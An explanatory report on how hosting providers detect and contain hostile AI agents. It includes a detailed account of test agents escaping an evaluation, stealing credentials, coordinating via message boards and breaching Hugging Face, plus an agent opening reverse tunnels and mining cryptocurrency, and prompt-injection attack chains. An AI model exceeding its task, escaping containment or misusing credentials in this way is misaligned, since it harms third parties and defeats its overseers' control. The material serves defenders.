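# How hosting providers can contain a compromised AI agent without harming other customers

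## What a hosting provider controls and how an agent turns hostile

A hosting provider rents servers, virtual machines, containers, storage or code sandboxes to customers, called tenants. Tenants who share a machine, address, network or platform are co-tenants, and most are strangers to one another. Some tenants now run AI agents on their rented machines. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can execute commands, call services and keep notes.

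An agent that harms others from hosted infrastructure is a hostile agent, whatever the cause. If its owner did not intend the harm, it is also a compromised agent. Containment means stopping or limiting further harm before anyone fully understands or repairs the cause. The provider is often well placed to do this because it controls the machine, the network connection and the account, but innocent people also use much of what it can switch off.

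### Kinds of hosting

A dedicated server is a whole physical computer for one tenant. A virtual private server (VPS) is one of several virtual machines on a physical computer, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Software called a hypervisor divides the hardware among them. In shared hosting, many tenants' websites run on a single operating system. A reseller rents capacity from the provider and rents it out again under its own name. With a serverless sandbox, the tenant supplies only code, and the provider starts a small isolated environment to run it.

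The table shows who controls what. Except for the sandbox, it draws on *Anti-Abuse Best Common Practices for Hosting and Cloud Service Providers* (2015), guidance from M3AAWG, an industry group that works against spam, malware and other network abuse. The last column, which follows from the others, gives the smallest workload (a running unit such as a process, container, virtual machine or job) that the provider can normally stop by itself.

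| Kind of hosting | Hardware | Operating system | Software | Smallest unit the provider can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated server | Provider | Tenant | Tenant | The whole machine |
| Virtual private server | Provider | Provider supplies it, tenant administers it | Tenant | One virtual machine |
| Shared hosting | Provider | Provider | Provider, apart from the tenant's own site | One website or process |
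| Reseller hosting | Provider or reseller | Reseller or its client | Reseller or its client | Depends on what the reseller rents |
| Serverless sandbox | Provider | Provider | Tenant's code on the provider's platform | One run of the code |

The sources disagree about who is responsible for the operating system on a VPS. M3AAWG assigns it to the provider. The *Shared Responsibility Model* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, assigns it to the tenant, along with its updates, the applications and the firewall settings. Both can be right, since the provider supplies the system and the tenant then usually has administrator rights over it. The AWS division is more useful for containment, because a provider cannot count on being able to kill a single process inside a tenant's virtual machine, but it can pause the machine or filter its traffic from outside.

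Some providers have also deliberately made themselves unable to inspect their customers' workloads. AWS says that nobody, whatever their rank, can log in to the host machines of Nitro, the system beneath its virtual servers, or read a tenant's memory or encrypted disks. AWS's *The Shared Responsibility Model* makes tenants of Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, responsible only for their code and its permissions, yet AWS staff have no access to the hosts on which that code runs. These are a vendor's descriptions of its own products, and a small VPS company may have no comparable restrictions. Where such restrictions hold, the provider can stop a workload but cannot check what was in it.

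### The parts of an agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent's loop as planning how to make progress, acting with the available tools, observing the outcome and repeating. The model only turns input into output, mostly text. Software around it, called the harness, gives it the task, finds a command in its reply, runs that command on a machine and returns the result as the next input. A working agent also needs a machine to run commands on, and credentials, which are the keys and tokens that let it into other services, including the one that runs the model. It has some form of memory, from a log of the current session to databases that outlast it.

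These parts are often in different places. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed practitioners about what agents run on for *Signals in the Noise*, and found a hybrid setup in which commands run on one machine while the reasoning happens at a model company, over the internet. Their example is Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which works directly on the files of the computer where it runs but does all its reasoning on Anthropic's servers. Products for hosting agents are designed around the same split. AWS, for example, offers one that works with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as those in its own catalogue.

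The company that rents out the machine normally cannot read the model's reasoning or switch the model off, and it has to ask the model company if it wants the agent's access closed. It can see encrypted connections to the model company's addresses, but Bollinger and colleagues warn that ordinary developers now produce so much of this traffic that its volume alone is a poor signal.

The exception is an agent that runs on rented graphics processors and uses an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. One interviewee put the minimum for a frontier-capable system at eight to sixteen of these processors. A single provider may then hold every part of the agent, and switching off the machine stops the agent unless it has already copied itself elsewhere.

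Providers do not need access to the model for most containment. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, points out that controls in the environment limit what an agent can reach or change regardless of its internal logic. A rule that drops all traffic to a victim's address works equally well on a hijacked agent, a malicious agent and an ordinary script. However, an agent with administrator rights inside a virtual machine may be able to turn off a firewall that runs in the same machine. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes a firewall that runs on the host computer, outside the small virtual machine, where the code inside cannot modify it. Tenants often have to ask for such limits. Modal, another sandbox company, says in its *Networking and security* documentation that a sandbox can connect to any public address unless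 the tenant restricts it.

Stopping the machine doesn't always stop the agent. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Anthropic moved the harness and the session log out of the container where the agent's commands run. If the container dies, the harness reports a failed command to the model, which can have a new container built from a standard recipe. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. Anthropic did this for reliability and security. But if a provider kills a hostile agent's container under this design, the same agent may be running commands in a new one moments later, unless the provider also stops the account from creating more.

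### Four causes of hostility

Text that an agent reads can redirect it. Language models take in instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can hide a command in a web page, email or file that the model may obey. This is called prompt injection. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for agents, describes a hypothetical attack that starts with such a command in a log file. An agent that monitors the logs reads the command and forwards it to the agents that repair systems, which have privileged access and carry out the attack. No step requires the attacker to break into a server.

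An attacker can also gain control with stolen credentials, without tricking the model. Whoever holds a tenant's keys can take over the tenant's agent or start a new one in the tenant's name and at the tenant's expense. The software around models is a good place to find keys because it tends to keep model keys, database logins and the right to run code together. Microsoft investigated break-ins at three such systems and found attackers collecting credentials, securing their access and using the victims' computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Anthropic's own earlier design had this weakness, because it kept credentials in the same container as the code that the model wrote. A prompt injection only had to get the model to read its own environment, and an attacker could then use the tokens found there to open new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic now keeps the tokens where the sandbox can't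 reach them. If a tenant has not done this, the provider should probably assume that the keys have already been copied off the machine.

An agent can also do damage without an attacker, by exceeding its task. Bollinger and colleagues cite a coding agent at AWS that was assigned to fix a routine bug in December 2025. It chose to delete and rebuild the live environment, and the service was down for 13 hours. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into other companies' systems. OpenAI described this conduct as misaligned with the goals of the models' assigned tasks.

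Some owners intend the harm. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on the security firm Sygnia's investigation of a lone attacker who used agents to complete a cloud intrusion in 72 hours that would have taken weeks without them. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that looked for exposed AI systems and recruited other agents into a cryptomining operation. In an operation like that, one provider may be hosting the criminal who runs the recruiting agent while other providers host the victims whose agents it recruited.

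Whether the provider should warn the tenant depends on that difference. After an injection, a theft or an agent's overreach, the tenant is a victim or at worst careless, and usually wants the harm to stop. M3AAWG's standard procedure suits such a tenant. The provider confirms the complaint, notifies the customer with instructions for fixing the problem, points to the terms they may have broken, allows time for a repair and checks that it worked. Suspension comes later, for customers who do not respond. For fraudulent accounts, M3AAWG says the provider should avoid alerting the account holders to what it is doing and should not let them retrieve their data. An owner who intends harm could use a warning to move the agent, destroy evidence or speed up the attack.

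The four causes can look identical from outside. A burst of login attempts against a stranger's server looks the same whether a thief, a poisoned log file or the account's owner set it off. If an attack takes only 72 hours and the provider's notice allows several days to reply, the attack may be over before the deadline. The 2015 guidance also could not have anticipated that a tenant's agent may be the one reading the tenant's email. M3AAWG's advice to keep several ways of reaching each customer, including by telephone, is still useful.

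### Who else gets hurt

Collateral damage is harm that a containment measure does to anyone or anything other than the hostile agent. It can affect three groups: the tenant's other workloads (the inner ring), co-tenants (the middle ring), and the people who depend on either (the outer ring). Suppose a software company runs an agent, a customer database and a booking site for medical clinics from one account, and the agent turns hostile. If the provider suspends the account, the database and the booking site go down too, and patients cannot book. If someone blocks an internet address that the company shares with forty co-tenants, their sites also become unreachable to their own customers.

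The outer ring can be very large, and the provider has no contract with its members and often doesn't know who they are. Bollinger and colleagues note that a vendor who builds an agent into a commercial product may serve hundreds of client organisations from the same infrastructure, all of which would lose the service if that one account were shut down. The rings do not rank harm by severity. A measure that affects only the inner ring but closes a clinic's booking system can be worse than one that takes forty hobby sites offline for an hour.

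Both a hostile agent and the provider's response to it can spread damage from one ring to the next through the layers that tenants share. The most obvious shared layer is the computer itself. An agent that mines cryptocurrency can slow down other tenants on the same computer, and a provider that powers off that computer stops them entirely. Isolating each session reduces this risk. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* describes a service that gives every user session its own small virtual machine and destroys it afterwards, so AWS can end one session without affecting others.

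Addresses are harder to separate. They are scarce under IPv4, the older internet addressing system, so providers often put many tenants behind one. M3AAWG says there is no reason to do this under IPv6, the newer system, and recommends giving each customer a separate /64, a block of 2^64 addresses. The victim of an attack can then block the offender without blocking everyone else on the same host. Mail systems and security companies also keep lists of bad sources, and a list's operator may add a whole range of addresses after enough complaints. Other tenants in that range can then have their mail refused, even if they never shared a machine with the hostile agent.

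Tenants also share the management interface, which they use to create, change and delete their servers. An agent that holds a tenant's management key may be able to reach every workload in the account and start new ones. M3AAWG therefore suggests limiting server creation and programmatic access for new customers. If the provider has to close the interface to everyone in an emergency, existing servers may keep running, but no tenant can repair or replace one.

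A reseller may have many tenants but appear to the provider as a single customer, so suspending its account may cut off dozens of businesses that the provider has never heard of. Resellers can also sell to other resellers, and M3AAWG observes that each extra step can delay the handling of abuse. A complaint to the provider's abuse desk, the team that handles such reports, may have to pass through several companies before it reaches anyone who can log in to the machine.

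All containment depends on having found the right workload. With a false positive, an innocent workload or tenant that the provider has flagged as hostile, everything the measure does is collateral damage. The choice among measures is mostly a matter of weighing speed against that kind of harm. From narrowest to widest, with some overlap in practice, they are:

1. Throttling, which limits the rate at which a workload or account can act without stopping it.
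2. Quarantine, which cuts a workload off from most of what it can reach but keeps it intact.
3. Credential cut-off, which disables the agent's keys, and with them anything else that uses the same keys.
4. Suspension, the reversible withdrawal of service from a whole account.
5. Termination, the permanent closure of the account, normally followed by deletion of its data.
6. Seizure or shutdown of a domain or server, along with every service on it.
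7. Blocking a shared address or cutting a network's upstream link, which can take down every tenant behind it.

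## An agent attack launched from rented infrastructure: July 2026

Between July 9 and July 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, datasets and small web applications. They launched the attack from a sandbox that someone else had rented from Modal, and they kept tools and stolen credentials in an account at a storage company. OpenAI had not intended the attack, so the agents were compromised in the sense that they exceeded their task. Four organisations each hosted part of the attack, and nobody connected the parts until July 20.

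OpenAI published the fullest account in a technical report on August 26, after the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings. Independent researchers also studied the agents' behaviour, but not how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so the dates of OpenAI's alerts and decisions rest mostly on the company's own account. All times are in UTC.

### OpenAI's own cluster

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI ran each agent in a container without direct internet access, and with fewer safeguards than its public products. The agents could install software packages from a shared store called Artifactory, which could download from the internet. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the store. They also found a way to make it contact outside websites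 for them.

Some of the test's tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the improvised message board were among those 198. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. Killing one container would have removed only one of these agents, and the others could still have read the findings it had posted on the board.

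On June 26 agents gained administrator rights over the package store. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries network ports on many machines to see which ones answer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the store to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI was both provider and tenant in this case, so it had no customer to notify, and if it had stopped the run, it would mainly have lost some test results. A commercial host with a paying customer would presumably find it harder to decide whether to stop a run. One likely reason for the advice is that a port sweep looks like ordinary work in a hacking test, though this is an inference.

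The agents' heavy use of the store knocked it offline late on July 4. On July 5 responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They shut the store down, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. Then they built a new store, blocked the routes they knew the agents had used, and removed the shared login from new workloads. The new store came online at 01:16 on July 6, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. At 00:06 on July 8, agents again reached the public internet through the store.

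The July 5 measures dealt with the weaknesses that responders had found, but OpenAI then gave capable agents the same test and access to the same kind of store. OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a board, and the June 27 responders had seen one too. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

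### Modal's customer

At 03:32 on July 9 an agent posted instructions on the board for breaking into an application that a Modal customer was running. The application served CyberGym, an earlier benchmark from the ExploitGym researchers, and it compiled and ran code from anyone on the internet without requiring a login. By 08:30 agents were running their own commands there, and by 20:16 two of them had a full administrator session inside the customer's container.

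Modal says that all of this took place within the customer's own container, that its isolation held and that the attack affected no other customer's workloads. OpenAI, relying partly on Modal's account, also concluded that the agents had not compromised the platform.

The harm was to systems outside the container. Agents used the container to query other companies' services with leaked credentials, forward requests through short-lived tunnels and post results to public paste sites. On July 12, they used it to download a 731 MB private CyberGym file from Hugging Face. At 22:59 that evening, they connected the container to Hugging Face's corporate VPN, its private staff network, then copied source code through the VPN.

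Modal recommends that customers require a login on anything public, limit which addresses can connect to it, and restrict outbound traffic to what the application needs. Restricting outbound traffic would probably have done the most to hinder attacks launched from the service, because a service that only compiles and runs submitted code may need few outside connections or none. Modal leaves that choice to the tenant, and this tenant had neither restricted outbound traffic nor required a login.

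It is also unclear who the tenant was. One of the Berkeley researchers behind CyberGym said he did not know who had set up the application, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Modal presumably had an account name and a way to contact the tenant. A victim who traced the attack to the container would have needed Modal to pass on a message or stop the workload.

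Modal's statement does not give the date when the company noticed the misuse or stopped the application. Its technology chief, Akshat Bubna, did not speak publicly about the customer's role until the end of July. In Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026), he attributed the break-in to vulnerable code the customer had written.

### The storage account at "Organization 1"

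OpenAI uses the name Organization 1 for a company that stores software packages and container images for its users. At 18:14 on July 9, agents found one user's credentials in a public archive of pasted text, and 45 minutes later they made their first upload. They used the account until July 13 to store attack payloads, more credentials and data returned by other services. OpenAI found no evidence of damage to Organization 1 beyond the use of this account.

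The account belonged to an innocent customer whose key had leaked. Suspending the account would have cut off the agents' storage, but also the owner's repository. Cancelling the leaked key would probably have stopped the uploads with less harm, but it would not have hidden the files already uploaded, some of which were public. OpenAI began a process to preserve and remove the agents' files only after its alert on July 19, so some had probably been public for more than a week.

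The attack also involved outside services other than Organization 1 and Modal. According to Reuters, OpenAI said its agents had broken into four accounts at four services, which OpenAI did not name.

### Hugging Face as target and host

The agents went to Hugging Face because they suspected it held material about their test. Hugging Face believes they wanted the solutions, but Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

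Hugging Face also hosted part of the attack on itself. A similar incident had occurred on May 26, when agents in a separate OpenAI workload used leaked user tokens to set up two web relays on Spaces, Hugging Face's service for running small applications. OpenAI has no evidence that the two incidents were connected. On July 10, agents found 14 working user tokens in a public Hugging Face dataset, all with permission to upload.

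At 04:35 on Saturday, July 11, agents uploaded a dataset that exploited the way Hugging Face processes its users' files. Three minutes later, one of the production machines that process these files, called workers, returned some of its confidential settings. The agents ran their first command on a worker at 16:07. In under 13 hours they went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters, and they ran code on 41 workers over the whole attack. A host that gave its customer until Monday to reply would have acted too late to stop any of this.

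The agents used a public Hugging Face dataset as their command channel, the route for sending instructions to compromised machines and collecting results. A script on each of these workers checked the dataset every five seconds for new commands, then uploaded the results to it. The channel was probably hard to spot because these machines were meant to read datasets. But as the dataset's host, Hugging Face could have removed it without affecting any other customer's data.

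Removing it might not have worked for long. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an attack that ran across many short-lived sandboxes, with command channels that were hosted on public services and could move by themselves.

Hugging Face followed this on July 27 with a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 on July 9 and 14:14 on July 13. That averages about 160 an hour, but the actions came in bursts, with a spike on July 11. Most of this record came from the agents' logs in the Modal sandbox, and Hugging Face retrieved only some of those logs, so the true number is probably higher. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed. A host could have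 treated those failures as a possible warning, since few ordinary customers fail so often and in so many ways.

### How Hugging Face found and stopped it

Hugging Face detected the break-in through a combination of signals from the language-model system that sorts its security alerts. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last recorded action came after the company's security team had cut off network access. That was about 58 hours after the first worker disclosed its settings, and most of those hours fell on a weekend.

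Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that alerts had been reaching people too slowly. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* goes further and accuses Hugging Face of ignoring alerts from its own defences. Kaspersky sells security products and was judging from outside, but the two accounts are compatible, because leaving an alert unopened until Monday is much the same as ignoring it.

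It is hard to say how much of the attack the cut-off prevented. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agent runs they studied ended early on July 12, before Hugging Face had expelled the intruders, and they could not establish why. The cut-off did stop some activity, since other agents were still copying source code on July 13, but the attack may already have been weakening.

The cleanup was much wider than the cut-off. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. SANS, a security training organisation, says Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure. Hugging Face also recommended that users replace their access tokens, which left some of the work to users who were not at fault. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five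 datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the credentials in the logs never left the company's systems. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before an incident. The advice applies to any abuse desk that plans to use a commercial model on attack logs.

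### Two investigations of one event

On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

At 12:03 on July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by accounts belonging to its package store. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud service that stores credentials, broke out of a container onto its host machine and created their own privileged workload. Agents in one of these runs had regained administrator access with signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store, which worked whether or not the earlier agents were still running.

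In the early hours of July 20, responders terminated six pods (groups of containers) and removed 22 administrator accounts, all created by the agents. They also disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used as message boards. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym entirely, removed research-platform workloads' access to the package store, and initially denied them all outbound network access. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. OpenAI says its customers noticed nothing, but its researchers had to delay other training runs, whereas on June 27 it could have stopped just one evaluation run.

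OpenAI's responders found the link to Hugging Face in the storage account. The files OpenAI had preserved from Organization 1 included Hugging Face credentials, which the responders asked Hugging Face to revoke. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same Organization 1 account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI said so publicly on July 21.

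Both investigations depended on evidence held by other hosts. OpenAI needed the files at Organization 1, and Hugging Face needed the logs on the Modal sandbox. If either host had terminated the account and deleted its data as soon as it noticed the abuse, investigators would have had a harder time reconstructing the attack, and OpenAI and Hugging Face might have taken longer to find each other.

### What each host could have seen

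The third column of the table is inference, based on the assumption that each host had ordinary records of logins, uploads and network connections. The companies' accounts do not confirm this in every case.

| Host | Earliest trace of the activity | How it may have looked to the host | First dated step against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Late May: a team saw the message board and forbidden internet access | Test agents misbehaving inside a closed system | July 5: shut down the package store |
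| Modal | July 9, 08:30: agents' commands in a customer's container | Normal at first, because the application ran strangers' code by design | None in its statement |
| Organization 1 | July 9, 18:59: first upload with the leaked credential | A known user uploading from a new address | July 19–20: OpenAI began having the files preserved and removed |
| Hugging Face | July 11, 04:35: upload of the malicious dataset | One user's dataset among many, then odd behaviour by the workers that processed it | July 13: cut off network access |

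A sandbox that runs submitted code has no obvious reason to open tunnels to other services or join another company's VPN. Modal could in principle have noticed either from the outbound connections, without reading the customer's data. The VPN connection was probably the clearest sign of the attack, but it came only about 15 hours before the last recorded action. To do much good, Modal would have had to react in the first days to the tunnels and relayed requests, which are harder to tell from legitimate use.

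Only OpenAI could read the agents' reasoning. One agent wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token, and that this was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI says the monitoring it now runs on such reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, it made this claim in hindsight, about a system it had improved after studying the incident.

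## Detecting a hostile agent and handling abuse reports

A provider that cannot read an agent's reasoning can learn that something is wrong either from its own telemetry (the records its systems keep of what workloads do) or from a complaint by someone who says the agent harmed them. Telemetry is usually faster, but most of the odd activity in it is innocent. A complaint points to a particular victim, but it may be false or arrive days late.

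### What a provider's own records show

M3AAWG advises hosts to scan their own networks, analyse traffic and monitor outgoing spam. Four kinds of record are likely to be most useful against agents.

| Record | What the provider learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Network flows | Which addresses exchanged data, when, on which ports and how much | What the data contained |
| Name lookups | Which services a workload tried to find | Lookups that the tenant encrypts and sends elsewhere |
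| Management-interface calls | Which key created servers, issued new keys or read stored secrets | Whether the owner, an agent or a thief was using the key |
| Processor use | When a workload suddenly runs at full load | Whether it is mining cryptocurrency, training a model or rendering a film |

A flow record is like a line on an itemised phone bill. The provider collects these records on its own network equipment, out of the agent's reach.

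After the Hugging Face intrusion, the security company Elastic compared other companies' public accounts of it with the detection rules Elastic sells. Because the comparison was retrospective and relied on secondhand accounts, it shows which records were relevant but does not show that the rules would have caught the attack. Elastic recommends watching for four outcomes: a service starts an unexpected command shell or downloader, something collects credentials, someone uses those credentials, or a new program contacts an unusual destination. The first two happen inside the tenant's machine, where a VPS provider normally cannot look. The other two often cross the provider's network or its management interface.

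A cloud provider can look for signs of stolen keys in the requests sent to the services it runs, even if it sees little of the tenant's machines. A thief who has just found a key usually has to query the cloud to learn which account the key belongs to and what it can do. Elastic's rules flag an identity's first such request, the use of one key from several addresses, and the rapid reading of many stored secrets.

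Encryption hides most of the rest. A hijacked agent can put stolen data into its normal requests to the company that runs its model. The login is valid, the tenant has approved the destination, and nobody in between can read the content. Elastic therefore treats traffic to model companies as background for an investigation, not as an alarm, while Bollinger and colleagues rate it among the most valuable traces of an agent. Both views make sense, because the traffic helps show that a workload contains an agent, but not that the agent is hostile. If a tenant's database server starts contacting a model company for the first time, the provider has a reason to check its other records.

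Attackers can also hide among ordinary web services, as the July agents did, so a list of known malicious domains is little help. Elastic recommends watching for a workload that contacts a service for the first time, especially just after it has encoded or split up data. However, a provider outside the machine sees only the contact, and many innocent workloads contact new services every day.

Some providers have given up the ability to inspect tenants' memory and disks, as AWS has on Nitro. Privacy law and customer contracts may restrict them further, and the restrictions differ between countries. Even flow records can be sensitive, since they can show who visited a clinic's website. M3AAWG advises giving each customer an identifier that only the provider can interpret, which lets the provider discuss a case with a victim or another host without naming the customer.

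Several signs may suggest that an agent rather than a person is behind an attack. Elastic lists some that Hugging Face's responders noticed, such as repeating actions that had already succeeded or following a skilled step with a malformed command. It recommends using them as context, not as grounds for blocking. Bollinger and colleagues consider continuous, machine-paced activity weak evidence because it is easy to imitate, and ordinary scripts are machine-paced too. Their interviewees had more confidence in two other signs: doing far more than a task requires, and using highly sophisticated methods for a trivial goal. A provider can recognise these only if it knows what the task was, which it rarely does.

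Providers also have to review the records they collect. *The Role of Web Hosting Providers in Detecting Compromised Websites* (Canali, Balzarotti and Francillon, 2013) tested 22 shared-hosting companies by running harmless imitations of common attacks on rented accounts for 25 days. One was a disguised program that tried every hour to connect to a chat server of the kind botnets used to receive commands. Eighteen companies fully blocked it, either by disabling the function that launched it or by filtering the connection, but none of them told the customer. Only one company noticed any of the attacks, and it took 17 days to report a well-known malicious file. The study is old and covers cheap hosting, so detection may have improved, but the companies that blocked the program took no further action on a clear warning.

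### The ROME case

In one documented case, a cloud provider's firewall exposed an agent whose developers had noticed nothing wrong. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent model, on Alibaba Cloud servers. Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from those servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

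The developers first treated this as an ordinary security incident, perhaps caused by a misconfigured rule or an outside intruder. But the violations came back at irregular intervals over several training runs. The developers then compared the firewall's alert times with their own logs and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. Nobody had asked the agent to produce this traffic, and its tasks did not require it.

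In one episode, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address, an encrypted connection that lets the outside machine send traffic back to the rented server. Because the server starts the connection, a firewall that filters only incoming connections does not stop it. The agent also mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors meant for training.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged network traffic that would have looked much the same if a thief had been using the servers. The developers' logs showed which of the agent's actions caused the traffic, but the developers had no reason to search them until they received the alerts. A provider that warns a tenant should therefore send exact times, addresses and ports, so that the tenant can match them to its agent's actions. *Let It Flow* does not report how many innocent workloads the same firewall flagged, so the case shows that such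 detection can work but not how reliable it is.

### Detecting a scan after four failures

Scanning is often the first outward sign of an attack. An attacker who doesn't know which addresses on a network are in use has to try many to find the ones that respond. Older detectors counted these attempts. Snort, a widely used tool, by default flagged a source that contacted five addresses within 60 seconds. An attacker can avoid such a rule by scanning more slowly, and a busy but harmless web crawler can trigger it.

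*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) looked instead at how many connections fail. Scanners guess at addresses, so their connections fail more often than those of legitimate visitors, who usually have a working address. In the traffic logs of two research laboratories, sources not known to be benign or hostile divided sharply into those whose connections never failed and those whose connections always failed.

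Their method is sequential hypothesis testing, which weighs the evidence after every observation and stops as soon as it is strong enough. The two hypotheses are that a source is benign or that it is a scanner. Suppose that benign sources succeed in 80% of their first contacts with new addresses, and scanners in 20%. The test keeps a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed results if the source is a scanner, divided by their probability if it is benign. The ratio starts at 1 and changes with each new address:

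- After a failure, the test multiplies it by 0.8/0.2 = 4.
- After a success, the test multiplies it by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4.

The operator chooses what share of scanners the test should catch, here 99%, and what share of benign sources it may wrongly flag, here 1%. This sets an upper threshold of 0.99/0.01 = 99 and a lower threshold of 0.01/0.99 = 1/99. Three failures in a row bring the ratio to 64, which is still below the upper threshold. A fourth brings it to 256, and the test flags the source as a scanner. Four successes in a row clear a source. Each success cancels one failure, so the test flags a source with mixed results once its failures outnumber its successes by four.

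The upper threshold limits false alarms because it allows an alarm only when a scanner is at least 99 times as likely as a benign source to produce the observed results. The chance of flagging a benign source is therefore at most 1/99 of the chance of catching a scanner, so it can't exceed about 1%.

The number of contacts needed depends on how well scanners guess. If α is the allowed false-alarm rate, β the required detection rate, and θ₀ and θ₁ the success rates of benign sources and scanners, the expected number for a scanner is approximately:

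$$E[N] = \frac{\beta \ln\frac{\beta}{\alpha} + (1-\beta)\ln\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}}{\theta_1 \ln\frac{\theta_1}{\theta_0} + (1-\theta_1)\ln\frac{1-\theta_1}{1-\theta_0}}$$

With the numbers above, the formula gives 5.4 contacts. The true average is about 6.6, because the formula assumes that the ratio lands exactly on a threshold, when it actually moves by factors of four. If scanners succeed 40% of the time, the formula gives 11.8 contacts, because they look more like everyone else.

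Real scanners' connection attempts failed almost every time, so the test was even faster in practice. At the larger laboratory, it needed 4.1 contacts on average, compared with 14.1 for Snort and 21.4 for Bro, the detector already in use there. It found 96% of the known and suspected scanners, while the other two found 15% or less. These percentages probably make the test look better than it is, and the researchers call their argument "nearly circular", because they had identified most of the suspected scanners by their share of failed connections, which is also what the test measures.

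The test is also aimed at outsiders who probe a site, while a host mainly needs to know when its own tenants probe others. Jung, Schechter and Berger (2004), in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, adapted it to find infected machines inside a network. They expected fewer false alarms than from connection-rate limiting alone, which treats every first contact as a failure until it succeeds. Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008), in *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*, developed a version based on how quickly a machine contacts new destinations. A host can run either test on its own flow records, without access to the tenant's machine.

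Detection is harder in cloud networks because tenants constantly start and stop machines, and innocent connections to a machine that has just shut down fail. Alsaleh and van Oorschot re-examined the test for such networks in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*. The table uses the original model to show how much these failures matter. It assumes that the operator keeps the settings above while the innocent workload's real success rate varies.

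| Share of an innocent workload's first contacts that succeed | Chance that the test flags it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 60% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |

A monitoring program that finds half of its targets switched off is as likely to end up flagged as cleared.

A hostile agent can evade the test by mixing its guesses with connections to servers it knows will answer. It can also divide a scan among many short-lived sandboxes that each make three attempts, since the test follows one source address at a time. Unlike an outside victim, the host knows which account owns the sandboxes, so it can combine their results. But no version of the test catches an agent that doesn't need to guess. The agents that used a leaked key at Organization 1 went straight to a working service and logged in.

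### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when hostile workloads are rare. Suppose that a provider runs 100,000 workloads, of which 20 are hostile. Each day its detector catches 95% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

- True alerts: 20 × 0.95 = 19.
- False alerts: 99,980 × 0.001 ≈ 100.

Only about one alert in six is real. If the provider suspended every workload on the list, it would cut off five innocent ones for each hostile one. Spending 15 minutes reviewing each alert instead would take about 30 hours, or roughly a working day for four people. With the 1% false-alarm rate from the scan example, there would be 1,000 false alerts a day.

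Catching more hostile workloads barely changes the share of alerts that are real. Catching all of them would add one true alert, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove 50 false ones. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.02% for half of all alerts to be real.

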